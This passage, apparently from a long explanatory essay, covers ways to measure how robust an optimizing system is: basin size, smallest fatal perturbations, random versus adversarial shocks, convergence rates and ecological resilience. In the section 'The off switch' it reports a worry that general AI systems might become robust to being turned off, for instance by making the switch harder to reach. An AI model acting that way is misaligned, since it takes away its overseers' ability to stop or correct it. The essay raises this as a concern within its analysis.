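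We can't work out that limit from the basin. Halving the step size leaves the leftward limit for a single push at 1.41 but halves the steady nudge that the program can withstand. Kosoy's objection therefore applies to one push, or to several with enough time between them. For faster disturbances, we also need to know how strongly the system pulls back.

Her objection doesn't cover changes to the rules, such as the ditch across the valley, unless the state includes whatever changes. We can easily include the step size by treating it as a second variable, and the formula for the first fatal push then describes one edge of the enlarged basin. No such formula covers every possible change to the code.

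Philosophers and biologists drew a similar distinction long before Flint. Lee and McShea's 2020 paper *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* grades goal-directed behaviour by persistence and plasticity, building on mid-twentieth-century work by Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. A bacterium swimming towards food is persistent if it gets back on course after a current knocks it aside. It is plastic if it can find the food from many different starting places. Kosoy's argument applies here too. If the current moves the bacterium only once, to a place from which it would have found the food anyway, plasticity already guarantees that it will arrive. Persistence is worth measuring separately when the current keeps flowing, or when we care whether the bacterium resumes its old course as well as whether it arrives.

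Ecologists needed to know more than the size of a basin, because a lake or forest may sit near one edge of a large one. In a 2004 paper on the resilience of ecosystems and the societies that depend on them, Walker, Holling and colleagues separated latitude, resistance and precariousness. Latitude is how far a system can change before it loses the ability to recover, which corresponds to the width of the basin. Resistance is how hard the system is to move. Precariousness is how close it currently is to the edge.

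Latitude, precariousness and resistance can each be measured for the square-root program at √2. Its latitude is the width of the unbroken stretch of basin around √2, which is 15.87. Its precariousness depends on the distance to the nearer edge, which is only 1.41. The largest steady nudge it can withstand, 0.0044 per step, is a reasonable measure of its resistance. Moving the program's resting point to the middle of the stretch would make it less precarious without increasing its latitude.

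### Why the number of dimensions depends on the description

So far we have counted the estimate as one dimension. The computer stores it as 64 bits, so we could equally count it as 64 dimensions, each with two possible values. If we flip each bit in turn while the estimate is at √2, the program recovers from 62 of the 64 flips.

Fifty-two of the bits hold the digits of the number, and flipping any of them leaves the estimate between 1 and 2. Eleven others hold the exponent, which sets the scale. Flipping any of ten of these makes the estimate smaller, but it always returns to √2. The largest reduction, by a factor of 2⁵¹², takes about 45,000 steps to reverse. Flipping the remaining exponent bit produces the format's code for "not a number", from which no arithmetic can recover. Flipping the last of the 64 bits, the sign, makes the program converge to −√2.

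We can therefore accurately describe the program as tolerating limited changes along its only dimension, or as tolerating any change along 62 of its 64 dimensions. If we restore the stopping rule, five of the smaller estimates are close enough to zero to halt the program, and the count drops from 62 to 57. Idle registers can inflate this count, just as they inflated the size ratio, because each register the program resets adds a dimension along which no change matters.

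Comparing the magnitudes of different perturbations raises a related problem. Altair points out in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* that the units for a particle's position are not necessarily comparable with those for its momentum. Suppose some measure of a system's success falls by 3 for every metre of displacement and by 4 for every unit of momentum, so the system seems more sensitive to momentum. If we record the displacement in kilometres instead, success falls by 3,000 per unit, and the system seems far more sensitive to position.

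Different kinds of disturbance can sometimes be measured on a common scale. For the ball in the valley, that scale is energy, because lifting the ball to a rim one metre high takes as much energy as giving it a speed of about 4.4 metres per second. Drought and the loss of a branch have no similar common scale, although a tree has to survive both. One could instead divide each disturbance by its usual size, so that a tree scores well if it survives a drought ten times as severe as normal. That requires a record of past disturbances, and the same tree would score differently if it grew somewhere drier.

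### Altair's proposals

In Conway's Game of Life, every dimension of the state is a cell with two possible values, so there is no need to choose units. Altair imagines a glider gun, a pattern that keeps sending out gliders, on an otherwise empty board, and ranks states by how many gliders they contain. He would flip one cell, run the board for 1,000 generations and count the gliders, then repeat for every cell on the board. A histogram of how many gliders each flip eliminates would show how the gun fails. He expects a sharp histogram, in which most flips eliminate either no gliders or practically all of them. If the gun failed gracefully, many flips would eliminate only some of the gliders.

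Altair hadn't run this test, but flipping each of the 64 bits in the square-root program gives the kind of all-or-nothing result he expects. If the program has enough time, it recovers fully from 62 of the flips and fails after the other two.

The share of flips that a pattern survives is a poor measure by itself, because it depends on how much empty board surrounds the pattern. If flipping any one of 300 cells wrecks a gun, the fatal flips are 3 percent of the possible flips on a board of 100 by 100 cells but only 0.03 percent on a board of 1,000 by 1,000. The number of fatal flips is a better measure, provided that the board is large enough to include them all.

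For continuous variables, Altair considers a gradient, the list of rates at which the optimization score changes as each variable moves slightly. Sorting these rates would show the most fragile dimensions, apart from the problem of units, and the length of the gradient would give one number for the whole state. He rejects that number because we care about robustness when we are unsure what will happen, and a gradient describes a single known state. A gradient also doesn't show how far away the edge of the basin is. In the square-root program, the effect of a tiny push fades to almost nothing after enough steps, and would even if the edge were a hundredth as far away.

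He prefers to put a probability distribution over starting states and look at the distribution of results, including its average and spread. This resembles basin stability, except that results can be better or worse instead of just success or failure. The results depend heavily on the choice of starting distribution. If pushes on the square-root program are spread evenly between 1 to the left and 1 to the right, all of them are harmless. If the range is five times as wide, about 36 percent are fatal.

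Altair doubts that any single measure of robustness will be intuitive, because a system can change along so many dimensions. Some variables, like a memory bit that holds a minus sign, have two values, one of which is ruinous. Others hardly ever matter, like a particle on the far side of the world, which has practically no effect unless it becomes a cosmic ray that flips that bit. These differences seem like a good reason to report the tolerated range for each variable, or at least for each kind of variable, before combining the ranges into one measure.

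The detailed results could also help locate the optimizer. Altair suggests that if changing certain cells destroys the optimization, the optimizer is in those cells. By this test, evolution has no particular location on Earth, because life would eventually refill any square mile that was destroyed. The test can also give the wrong answer, because switching on some distant empty cells might create a pattern that flies in and wrecks the gun, even though those cells were not part of it. Flipping one cell at a time avoids most such cases, since a lone live cell dies at the next step.

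### What happens when someone flips the cells

*Conway's game "Life" perturbed* (Vidunas and Vaicekauskas, 2025) works out what single-cell flips do to nine of the most common patterns. It assumes that flips are rare enough that the grid always settles before the next one, so each flip is a single push in Kosoy's sense.

For example, the block, a square of four live cells, recovers if any one of its cells is killed, because the empty corner then has exactly three live neighbours and comes alive again at the next step. But switching on a single empty cell within two cells of the block changes it into something else in 28 of 32 cases. Eight of these flips leave a beehive (a ring of six cells), four leave a boat, and the rest lead to larger patterns or an empty grid.

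| Pattern | Live cells | Fatal flips | Fatal flips per live cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinker | 3 | 25 | 8.3 |
| Tub | 4 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Block | 4 | 28 | 7.0 |
| Glider | 5 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Boat | 5 | 33 | 6.6 |
| Beehive | 6 | 38 | 6.3 |
| Ship | 6 | 41 | 6.8 |
| Loaf | 7 | 43 | 6.1 |
| Pond | 8 | 52 | 6.5 |

The blinker ties for the fewest fatal flips in total but has the most per cell, while the loaf has the second most in total and the fewest per cell. If flips strike every cell of the grid equally often, the total is the right figure, because a larger pattern is a larger target. The per-cell figure is better for judging whether a pattern's shape protects it.

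Vidunas and Vaicekauskas also looked for patterns that no flip could destroy, or groups of patterns that flips could only turn into one another. They searched grids of up to 10 by 10 cells with opposite edges joined, starting from a block and following the results of repeated flips. They found only the empty grid, which survives every flip because a lone live cell dies. The most robust state in the game is therefore an empty grid where nothing happens, so robustness alone is a poor measure of optimization.

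Whether a pattern survives a perturbation also depends on the target. A flip may move a glider onto a new path but leave it a glider. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas treat patterns as the same if they differ only in position or orientation, so they would count this as survival. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* also sorts the possible perturbations by whether they destroy the glider. By contrast, *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* concludes that a glider is not an optimizing system because, like a satellite, it doesn't recover its original path.

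*Resilient Life* (Cika, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) tested many patterns that maintain or restore themselves and found that resilience was rare. Each perturbation added or killed one or two live cells, and the paper used three measures of recovery. Equality requires the final pattern to be identical to the original. Inclusion also accepts a larger pattern that contains the original, such as the original with debris beside it. The cosine measure gives partial credit based on how much the two patterns overlap.

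Still lifes tended to be brittle, and those that ranked high on one measure rarely ranked high on the others. No still life was the most resilient to more than one type of perturbation. Symmetry didn't help, but patterns that filled about half of their area with live cells were somewhat more resilient. These results support Altair's doubt about using a single number, since the patterns' ranking changed with both the disturbance and the standard of recovery, even in a world with one kind of variable.

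All of these tests change cells but not the rules. *Does Life Resist Asynchrony?* (2010) considers what happens when the cells no longer all update at the same moment. *Perturbing the topology of the Game of Life increases its robustness to asynchrony* also changes which cells count as neighbours, and reports that this makes the game more robust to asynchronous updating. One disturbance therefore partly offsets the other, unlike in the square-root program, where two changes that were harmless separately broke the program when combined.

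### How much of a disturbance one component cancels

These tests measure whether a whole system recovers, but not how much any one part contributes. A room that has cooled by a degree may warm up because the thermostat turns on the heating or because warmth leaks in from next door. J Bostock, another writer on LessWrong, proposes a way to separate the two causes in *Mathematically-Defined Optimization Captures A Lot of Useful Information*.

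Let p be an earlier quantity that someone disturbs, such as the room's temperature at noon, and let f be a later one, such as its temperature at one o'clock. Let A be the component under study, here the thermostat and heater. Bostock compares how much f changes for a very small change in p in two cases. In the first, A responds as usual. In the second, A is frozen, which means that it does whatever it would have done without the disturbance:

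Op = −log(change in f with A responding ÷ change in f with A frozen)

Suppose a room's temperature drops by one degree at noon. If the heater carried on as before, the room would still be half a degree too cold at one o'clock, but with the thermostat working, it is only an eighth of a degree too cold. The ratio of the second error to the first is a quarter, so the thermostat scores 2 bits, using logarithms to base 2. The score excludes the half degree that the room would recover without the thermostat's help. A thermostat that can't detect the temperature scores zero, because it does the same thing whether or not the temperature drops, and one that makes the disturbance worse scores below zero. If the thermostat overshoots and leaves the room too warm, the ratio is negative and has no real logarithm, so the formula gives no usable score.

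The bottle cap scores zero on this measure too, because freezing it makes no difference to a molecule that someone has moved outside.

Over short times, a component can score below zero while steadily moving the system towards its target, as the square-root program shows. Let A be the part of the program that computes the slope, and let f be the estimate after 100 steps. At √2, a small push shrinks to about 20 percent of its size in that time, whereas it would stay the same if A were frozen, so A scores 2.3 bits. If the program starts at 0.1 instead, the estimate rises towards √2, reaching about 0.22 after 100 steps, but A scores about −1.1 bits. This is because the higher of two nearby estimates climbs faster, so the gap between them more than doubles before it eventually closes.

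Bostock's measure is also local by design, since it depends on the response to very small changes around one history. A thermostat with a weak heater might score well because it cancels nearly all of a one-degree drop, but fail in a cold snap that requires more heat than the heater can produce. Bostock suggests adding up the effect along a path of larger and larger disturbances to find the total variation the component removes. The sum would include the point at which the heater reaches full power, but it covers only one variable at a time.

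## Random perturbations and worst-case perturbations

An engineer who says that a bridge can withstand storms may mean that it will survive most of them, or that it will survive every storm up to a certain strength. Claims about a system's tolerance have the same ambiguity, and the two meanings call for different measurements:

- How likely is a random perturbation, drawn from a stated distribution, to stop the system from returning to its target?
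- How small can a perturbation be and still stop the system, if someone chooses it for that purpose?

Basin stability is the probability that the system returns after a random perturbation. For the worst case, the measure is the size of the smallest fatal perturbation, meaning the smallest one that prevents the system from returning. Finding it requires a norm, which is a rule that gives every perturbation a size, but not a probability distribution over perturbations.

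Suppose the square-root program has settled at √2 and keeps running after a random kick to its estimate. How often it returns to √2 depends on the distribution of kicks. If the kick is equally likely to be anything from 5 to the left to 5 to the right, the program returns 64 percent of the time. If the range is 50 in each direction, it returns only 22 percent of the time, and if the kicks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, it returns 99.8 percent of the time. In all three cases, the smallest kick that prevents a return is 1.41 to the left, which puts the estimate at zero.

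The smallest fatal kick depends on the norm. If we measure a kick by the positive factor it multiplies the estimate by, no kick can reach zero, so the smallest fatal kick goes to the right and multiplies the estimate by 11.2.

*Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths, 2015) defines the "stability threshold" as the size of the smallest fatal perturbation. It compares this threshold to the rating of a bulletproof vest, since a buyer wants to know how much bullet energy the vest is guaranteed to stop.

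Their first example is a pendulum under a constant turning force, similar to models of a generator in a power grid. The pendulum can rest at an angle, like a generator in step with the grid, or keep turning, like one that has fallen out of step. When the force is weak, the smallest kick that sets the resting pendulum turning is in the direction of the force. When the force is above about 0.15, on a scale where gravity's maximum opposing force is 1, the smallest such kick is against it. Yet at every strength they tested, random kicks against the force are less likely on average to set the pendulum turning than random kicks in its direction.

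Klinshov and his coauthors conclude that basin stability fails to detect which kicks are more dangerous. This seems unfair, because basin stability and the size of the smallest dangerous kick each give the correct answer for a different kind of perturbation. An operator who expects random kicks should worry more about those in the direction of the force, while one who expects sabotage should worry about the smallest kick, in any direction, that pushes the system out of its basin.

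### How far the answers differ in many dimensions

Suppose the basin lies in a 10,000-dimensional state space and has a flat edge at distance 1 from the target. A perturbation of length 10 in a random direction almost never crosses that edge.

Only the component of the kick that points straight at the edge helps the state cross it. Let r be the length of the kick and n the number of dimensions. The squares of the kick's n components add up to r², and because the direction is random, each square has the same average, r²/n. A typical component therefore has a size of about r/√n, which is 0.1 when r is 10 and n is 10,000. The kick usually moves the state only a tenth of the way to the edge, or the same distance away from it.

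To find the exact probability, picture all the kicks of length r as the surface of a sphere around the target. The edge of the basin is a plane that cuts off a cap, and the probability of crossing is the cap's share of the surface. Let t be the kick's component towards the edge divided by its length, so that t runs from −1 to 1. The kicks with a given t form a smaller sphere whose radius is proportional to √(1 − t²). The area of a thin slice at t is then proportional to (1 − t²)^((n−3)/2), and for an edge at distance d:

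share = ∫ (1 − t²)^((n−3)/2) dt from d/r to 1 ÷ the same integral from −1 to 1

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so equally thick slices have equal areas and the share is (1 − 0.1) ÷ 2, or 45 percent. In 10,000 dimensions the exponent is about 5,000, and nearly all the area lies close to t = 0.

| Dimensions | Chance that a random kick of length 10 crosses an edge at distance 1 |
|---|---|
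| 3 | 45% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ |

A kick aimed straight at the edge crosses it as soon as its length exceeds 1, while a random kick in 10,000 dimensions has to be about 100 long to cross it even one time in six. In n dimensions, a random kick has to be about √n times as long as an aimed one to have that chance of crossing.

The result doesn't depend on the basin having only one edge. If the basin were a cube with two walls in each dimension, all at distance 1, it would have 20,000 walls, and the chance of crossing any of them would be at most 20,000 times as large, or about 10⁻¹⁹. Groisman's ring of oscillators is a less artificial example, in which the smallest fatal push is much smaller than a fatal push in a typical direction.

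Klinshov and colleagues derived a rule for curved edges, which applies to kicks only slightly longer than the smallest fatal one. If σ is the length of the smallest fatal kick, q the length of the random kicks and N the number of variables, then:

chance of failure ∝ (q − σ)^((N−1)/2)

The possible kicks of size q form a sphere that extends past the edge of the basin, which is at distance σ, by q − σ. The patch of the sphere beyond the edge has a width proportional to the square root of q − σ, and its area is proportional to that width raised to the power N − 1, where N is the number of variables. With 100 variables, halving q − σ makes failure about 800 trillion times less likely.

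This makes sampling a poor way to find the smallest fatal perturbation. In one of their networks, Klinshov and his coauthors gave the nodes random kicks with a total length of 0.8 as they strengthened the coupling. Judging by these samples, basin stability seemed to reach 1 well before the coupling was strong enough to make every such kick safe.

### Searching for the smallest fatal perturbation

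Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, describe a search that looks for the dangerous direction deliberately. It starts with random kicks from a region around the target, which shrinks each time one of them turns out to be fatal. The smallest fatal kick found in this way is the starting point for the main search:

1. Keep the size of the kick fixed and turn it towards the direction that makes the system deviate most from its target later on.
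2. Make the kick slightly smaller, and check that it is still fatal.
3. Repeat until no further reduction is possible, using smaller reductions towards the end.

The first step uses the later deviation because nobody can directly measure how far a state lies beyond the edge of the basin. A system that starts just outside the edge lingers near it before moving away, while one that starts further out leaves sooner. A large deviation after a set time suggests that a smaller kick could still push the system out of the basin. Halekotte and Feudel adapted the method from fluid dynamics, where Kerswell and colleagues use it to look for the "minimal seed", the disturbance with the least energy that makes a smooth flow turbulent.

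In the square-root program, the only directions are left and right. A kick of size 3 to the right does no permanent harm, but one to the left sends the program to −√2, so the search selects left and then shrinks the kick until it reaches 1.41. At size 16, kicks in both directions lead to −√2 and the final deviations are equal. If the search happens to select right, it shrinks the kick to 14.5 and stops, because slightly smaller kicks in that direction are harmless. This is a local minimum, about ten times as large as the smallest harmful kick.

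Running the search from many starting points reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The search gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest fatal kick, because there may be a smaller kick than any it found.

Klinshov and his coauthors use another method that follows the edge of the basin. They move outwards from the target until the system no longer returns, locate the edge by repeatedly halving the interval, and approximate the edge there with a flat surface. They then step towards the point on that surface nearest the target and repeat the process from the new point on the edge. This method works only if the edge is smooth.

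For networks, they also had a way to choose good starting points. With no links, each node in their example has its own basin, from −1 to 1 − a, where a is a constant between 0 and 1, so the smallest fatal kick pushes a single node up by 1 − a. They then strengthened the links gradually and followed each local minimum as it moved. They checked for new minima in networks of up to 100 nodes and found none.

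They also estimated the chance of having missed a better minimum. Suppose the search starts from random fatal kicks that exceed the best known threshold by ε, and a hidden threshold lies δ below the known one. Each time the search ends at the known minimum again, the chance that the hidden one exists falls by a factor of roughly (1 + δ/ε)^((N−1)/2). With 100 variables and δ a tenth of ε, the factor is about 110, so a few repetitions seem enough to make a missed minimum unlikely.

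This estimate could miss a narrow notch in the edge of the basin, because it assumes that the edge curves in a similar way at both places. Each repetition also needs a random fatal kick to start from, and by the same authors' rule such kicks become extremely rare as ε shrinks.

### Weak points in networks

The direction of the smallest fatal perturbation can be as useful as its size, because it shows where the system is weak. Halekotte and Feudel tested this on a model of the power grid of Great Britain with 120 nodes and 165 transmission lines. In the target state, all the nodes run at the same frequency. Halekotte and Feudel perturbed only the frequencies, because the model's other variables, the phases, have different units. Perturbing the phases too might have revealed a smaller fatal perturbation.

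The smallest shock they found depends on a single line that connects the seven northernmost nodes to the rest of the grid. Five of these nodes consume power and two generate it, so the line already carries a heavy load. The shock slows the seven nodes and speeds up others further away. This difference in frequency builds up a difference in phase, which overloads the line, and the grid falls out of step.

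This finding is about the shape of the network, not Scotland's electricity supply, because Halekotte and Feudel placed the generators at random and gave every line the same capacity. They also found that tiny changes to the shock led to different kinds of failure, which suggests that the basins are tangled together near the edge. A shock might then cause a failure even if a slightly larger one is harmless, so they stopped shrinking the shock only after several harmless results in a row.

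They also applied the search to 59 networks of plants and their pollinators, built from field records of which species interact. The target is a state in which all the species survive. In a network from Morant Point in Jamaica, ten species form a branch connected to the rest of the network by a single link. The smallest fatal shock reduces populations in the branch and increases those of most other species, which compete with them. All ten species in the branch eventually die out. The weak points of the other networks also involved specialists, which are species that depend on few partners.

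In both examples, the shock works because it pushes different parts of the network in opposite directions. Random shocks rarely do this, so average survival can be high even in a network with an obvious weak point. Adding links doesn't always help. In the networks that Klinshov and his coauthors studied, a strongly connected node was harder to dislodge with an upward kick but easier to dislodge with a downward one. Once the total strength of its links reached about 0.6, the downward kick became the more dangerous.

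### Guaranteeing a lower bound

To prove that every perturbation below some size is harmless, we need an argument that covers all of them at once. A Lyapunov function can provide one. It is a quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it decreases as the system moves.

For the ball in the valley, this quantity is energy. Friction drains energy whenever the ball moves, so a ball with too little energy to climb over the rim will never gain enough and must end up at the bottom. For a rim one metre high, the escape speed without friction is 4.4 metres per second, which is a guaranteed lower bound on the true escape speed. The true speed is slightly higher because friction slows the ball on its way up.

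For the square-root program, we can use the distance between the estimate x and √2. Each step changes it as follows:

new distance = old distance × |1 − 0.004x(x + √2)|

The factor is below 1 for every x between 0 and about 21.7, but not all of those estimates are safe. From 18, for example, the next step lands closer to √2 but below zero. We need a region that the estimate can't leave while its distance from √2 is falling. The interval from 0 to 2√2 is such a region, because it contains exactly the points less than √2 away from the root. Any estimate inside it stays inside and converges to √2.

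Every kick smaller than √2 is therefore harmless. The search found a fatal kick of size √2, so the smallest fatal kick has size exactly √2.

They usually don't meet, and a different Lyapunov function would have left a gap here too. An obvious choice is (x² − 2)², the function that the program minimizes. Near √2, it is below 4 when x is between 0 and 2, and the program can't leave that interval either. But 2 is only 0.59 from √2, so it guarantees safety only for kicks of up to 0.59 in either direction. This guarantee is valid but covers less than half of the true range.

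There is no general method for finding a good Lyapunov function. Klinshov and his coauthors consider this a serious limitation, since proofs that a suitable function exists often don't show how to construct it. For a large network, we may therefore have an upper bound from a search but no useful lower bound.

### Adversaries who watch and repeat

A smallest fatal perturbation is a single kick. An adversary may be able to kick again, watch what happens and change plans.

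Even tiny perturbations can matter when they are repeated. Nudging the square-root program's estimate left by 0.005 at every step eventually pushes it past zero. If a coin toss decides the direction of each nudge instead, the nudges mostly cancel, and the estimate typically stays within about 0.03 of √2.

How many pushes the ball needs to escape the valley depends on their timing. Suppose someone pushes it each time it passes the bottom, changing its speed by 0.1 metres per second. Without friction, 45 pushes in the direction of its motion send it over a rim one metre high. If the pushes go with or against the motion at random, it takes about 2,000 on average. Now suppose the ball loses 5 percent of its speed between pushes. Even perfectly timed pushes cannot get it above 2 metres per second, because at that speed it loses as much between pushes as each push adds. Perfectly timed pushes three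 times as strong would let it escape.

An adversary who knew the rule and the starting state exactly could work out the best sequence of pushes in advance, without watching the ball. Observation helps when something is uncertain, such as the amount of friction, because the adversary can then correct the timing of the pushes.

A claim that a system withstands adversaries means little unless it specifies limits on what they can do, because an adversary without limits could replace the system with a different one. The limits should cover which variables the adversary can change, by how much and how often, and what the adversary knows. People who train machine-learning systems to resist misleading inputs must also decide which changes to an input an attacker may make.

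It can also be hard to separate random from adversarial perturbations by size alone. *Draft* compares a distant pattern that flies in and wrecks a glider gun to an asteroid. A single five-cell glider might be enough. If we switch on five random cells on an empty 100 by 100 board, the chance that they form a glider is about one in five trillion, and most gliders would miss the gun anyway. An adversary can draw a glider on the right course on the first try. *Draft* adds that more powerful optimizers will be better able to guard against such asteroids.

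A commenter on Flint's essay suggested grading how agentic a system is by how many kinds of perturbation it can withstand, such as random and adversarial ones, and credited the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The commenter couldn't remember where Dennett had written this, but guessed *The Intentional Stance*. That book is best known for a different test, whether we can reliably predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Without a supporting passage, it is safer to treat the grading as the commenter's own idea.

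Surviving worst-case perturbations is a stronger achievement than surviving random ones only when the same size limit applies to both. A system that survives every perturbation an adversary could choose up to size 2 also survives every random perturbation up to that size, but it may still fail after larger random ones.

### The off switch

The commenter who proposed the rock in the box had a more basic objection to measuring perturbations by their size. A tiny physical change, such as flicking an advanced AI's off switch, can turn a powerful optimizing system into one that does nothing. The commenter argued that we can't measure a perturbation's size in an interesting way until we know which parts of the system do the optimizing. That would make the measurement circular for Flint, who wants to recognize optimizing systems without first identifying an optimizer.

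The commenter's solution was to define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as planning towards a goal, rather than by its results. They admitted that this definition would exclude evolution and probably needed broadening.

Flint replied that he would love to hear more about the computational approach, but he did not directly answer the point about the switch. He had already accepted in *The ground of optimization* that microscopic changes can disable a robot or reverse its goal. Another commenter pointed out that a well-built AI should survive the loss of a server or some corrupted data. In reply, Flint agreed that present systems tend to be brittle. He distinguished hardening a system, so that disturbances rarely reach its core, from building one whose core returns to a stable state after a disturbance. He thought we really want the second. On this view, the off switch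 is a real weakness, and the measurement correctly reflects it.

The objection is much weaker against a measure that averages over random perturbations than against one that uses the worst case. Suppose a robot has a terabyte of memory, or 8 trillion bits, and a thousand of them are critical. Flipping one bit at random then disables the robot about once in 8 billion times, while deliberately flipping a critical bit always does. Measured by the smallest fatal change, the robot is among the weakest systems, even if it can move a ball past obstacles that would stop a ball moved by gravity alone.

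It might be better to measure a change by the effort needed to bring it about than by its physical size. Flipping a switch may take only a light touch, but someone has to get into the room first, and a system that can lock the door makes that harder without altering the switch. In his comment on Flint's essay, Shah worried that increasingly general AI systems might become robust to attempts to turn them off. The smallest change that would disable such a system could still be a single bit, even as flipping that bit took more and more effort.

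With this scale, we wouldn't have to identify the optimizer, but we would have to decide where the perturbation begins. The locked door counts towards the system's robustness if the adversary starts outside the building, but not if the adversary is already at the switch.

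## Measuring how fast a system converges

A system that recovers from every likely perturbation may still be of little use if it recovers too slowly. Speed can mean how quickly the distance to the target shrinks once the system is close, or it can mean the hitting time, which is how long the system takes to enter the target set from a particular starting state. The hitting time varies with the starting state, so a single figure for the whole basin has to be an average or a maximum.

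### The rate close to the target

Close to √2, each step of the square-root program multiplies the error by 0.984. This factor is the derivative of the program's rule, x × (1.008 − 0.004x²), at √2:

derivative = 1.008 − 0.012x² = 1.008 − 0.024 = 0.984

The error therefore halves in ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.984, or about 43 steps.

Linearization replaces a rule with its straight-line approximation at a resting point. With several variables, the derivative becomes a matrix, and the matrix's eigenvalues replace the single number 0.984. Each real eigenvalue belongs to a direction in which a disturbance shrinks or grows without turning. If the system changes continuously, a disturbance shrinks as e^(−3t) along a direction with eigenvalue −3 and as e^(−t) along one with eigenvalue −1. If an eigenvalue is complex, the system spirals, and the real part gives the rate. After a while, only the slowest direction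 matters, because the disturbance has died away in the others. *The stability of mutualism* describes this direction as the bottleneck for the return to equilibrium, but adds that after a larger disturbance the fast and slow directions both affect the return.

For some systems this calculation gives no useful rate. The update that replaces x with the average of x and 2 ÷ x has a derivative of 0 at √2, so each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one. Starting from 1, it comes within 0.01 of √2 in two steps. Gradient descent on x⁴ has a derivative of exactly 1 at the minimum, so the error has no fixed half-life. With Flint's step size of 0.001, it takes about 1.25 million steps to get from 1 to 0.01.

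### How long a start takes to arrive

If every step, including the first, multiplied the error by 0.984, the hitting time from any start would be easy to calculate. The table compares that prediction with the number of steps the square-root program takes to get within 0.01 of √2.

| Start | Predicted from the rate near √2 | Actual steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 151 | 160 |
| 1.0 | 231 | 260 |
| 0.1 | 302 | 600 |
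| 0.001 | 307 | 1,170 |
| 0.000001 | 307 | 2,040 |

The prediction is nearly right for a start at 1.3 but far too low for a start near zero. Zero is also a resting point of the rule, though an unstable one at the edge of the basin. Near zero, the estimate grows by only 0.8 percent per step, so starting ten times closer to zero adds about 289 steps.

Hitting time has no maximum without the stopping rule, because a start can always be closer to zero and take longer. Under the rule, the slowest starts that arrive take about 2,900 steps. The average is about 350 steps if the starts are spread evenly between 0 and √2, since very few are close enough to zero to take thousands.

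*Return times and resilience*, an appendix on ecological models, says it is a common error to extrapolate from local results to global ones. It points out that if stability to small perturbations guaranteed stability to large ones, ecosystem managers would never need to take precautions.

### Disturbances that grow before they shrink

Even near the target, where linearization is accurate, a system can begin by moving the wrong way. In 1997, the ecologists Michael Neubert and Hal Caswell introduced a measure of this called reactivity. It is the fastest rate at which any small disturbance grows at the moment it occurs, relative to its size. If r is the distance from the target, then:

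reactivity = largest possible value of (1/r)(dr/dt) at time 0

For a linear system dX/dt = AX, reactivity equals the largest eigenvalue of ½(A + Aᵀ), where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The system is reactive if this eigenvalue is positive.

Broda, Haslam-Hyde and Zeeman (2025), in *A Radial and Tangential Framework for Studying Transient Reactivity in Two-Dimensional Systems*, give an example with two variables:

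dx/dt = −x − 8y

dy/dt = −3y

The eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so every disturbance eventually disappears. But while y is shrinking, it pushes x away from zero. From x = −0.4 and y = 0.9, the distance to the target rises by about 67 percent, peaks at around t = 0.5, and returns to its starting value at about t = 1.3. The reactivity is 2.1. The distance takes about 6 units of time to fall to 1 percent of its starting value, whereas an estimate from the slower eigenvalue alone gives 4.6.

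Reactivity depends on how one measures distance. Recording y in millimetres instead of centimetres makes its values ten times as large and changes the 8 in the first equation to 0.8. The eigenvalues are still −1 and −3, but the reactivity falls from 2.1 to −0.9, so no disturbance grows in the new units. Broda and her colleagues similarly warn that the standard textbook step of rewriting a system in terms of its eigenvector directions hides transient growth. Anyone who claims that a system is reactive should therefore give a reason for measuring distance the way they do, such as the harm that each variable does.

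In ecology, the early growth of a perturbation can matter more than the system's eventual return to equilibrium. Neubert, Caswell and Solow (2008), in *Reactivity and the transient responses of ecological systems to perturbations*, report that models of very different ecosystems, from nutrient cycling in lakes to predators and prey, are highly reactive. *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability* finds that reactivity can predict extinction risk better than the usual stability measures, particularly when perturbations are frequent. This makes sense because the next perturbation may arrive while the last one is still growing. *Functional motifs in food webs and networks* uses a theorem to show that a whole food web is at least as reactive as any of its parts, so adding species doesn't remove the problem.

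### Engineering and ecological resilience

Ecologists have also questioned whether speed of return is the right thing to measure. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) distinguished stability from resilience. He defined stability as the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with more stable systems returning faster and fluctuating less. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb changes and keep the same relationships between populations.

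One of Holling's examples was the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the fir forests of eastern Canada. It is very rare most of the time, but there had been six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Outbreaks happen when the forest is full of mature fir and several unusually dry years come in a row. An outbreak kills much of the fir, which makes room for the spruce and birch that fir would otherwise crowd out. The insect's numbers swing enormously, so the system has low stability. Yet the budworm, its predators and all three kinds of tree persist, and he argued that they persist because of the swings.

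He suggested measuring resilience by the area of the basin and the height of the lowest point on its rim, and stability by the slopes near the equilibrium. The area is close to the basin size, the height is close to the smallest fatal perturbation, and the slopes correspond to the local rate. He doubted that ecologists would often know enough about a real system to calculate any of these measures.

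In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996), Holling renamed what he had earlier called stability "engineering resilience", which he measured by resistance to disturbance and speed of return. He used "ecological resilience" for the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it flips into another regime. He argued that people who assume a system has only one stable state will tend to measure speed of return, because on that assumption there is no basin edge to cross.

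Holling uses African grasslands to argue that a system can recover quickly from small disturbances and still have a small basin. Wild herds used to graze the grasslands in short, intense bursts, which kept a balance between deep-rooted grasses that survive drought and more productive grasses that don't. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The productive grasses displaced the deep-rooted ones and yields rose, but a drought could then let woody shrubs take over. Holling concludes that ecological resilience falls in such cases "even though engineering resilience might be great". He gives no return times, so the case supports his claim about lost resilience better than his claim about speed. It does show that steady output is poor evidence of a large basin.

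### What each number depends on

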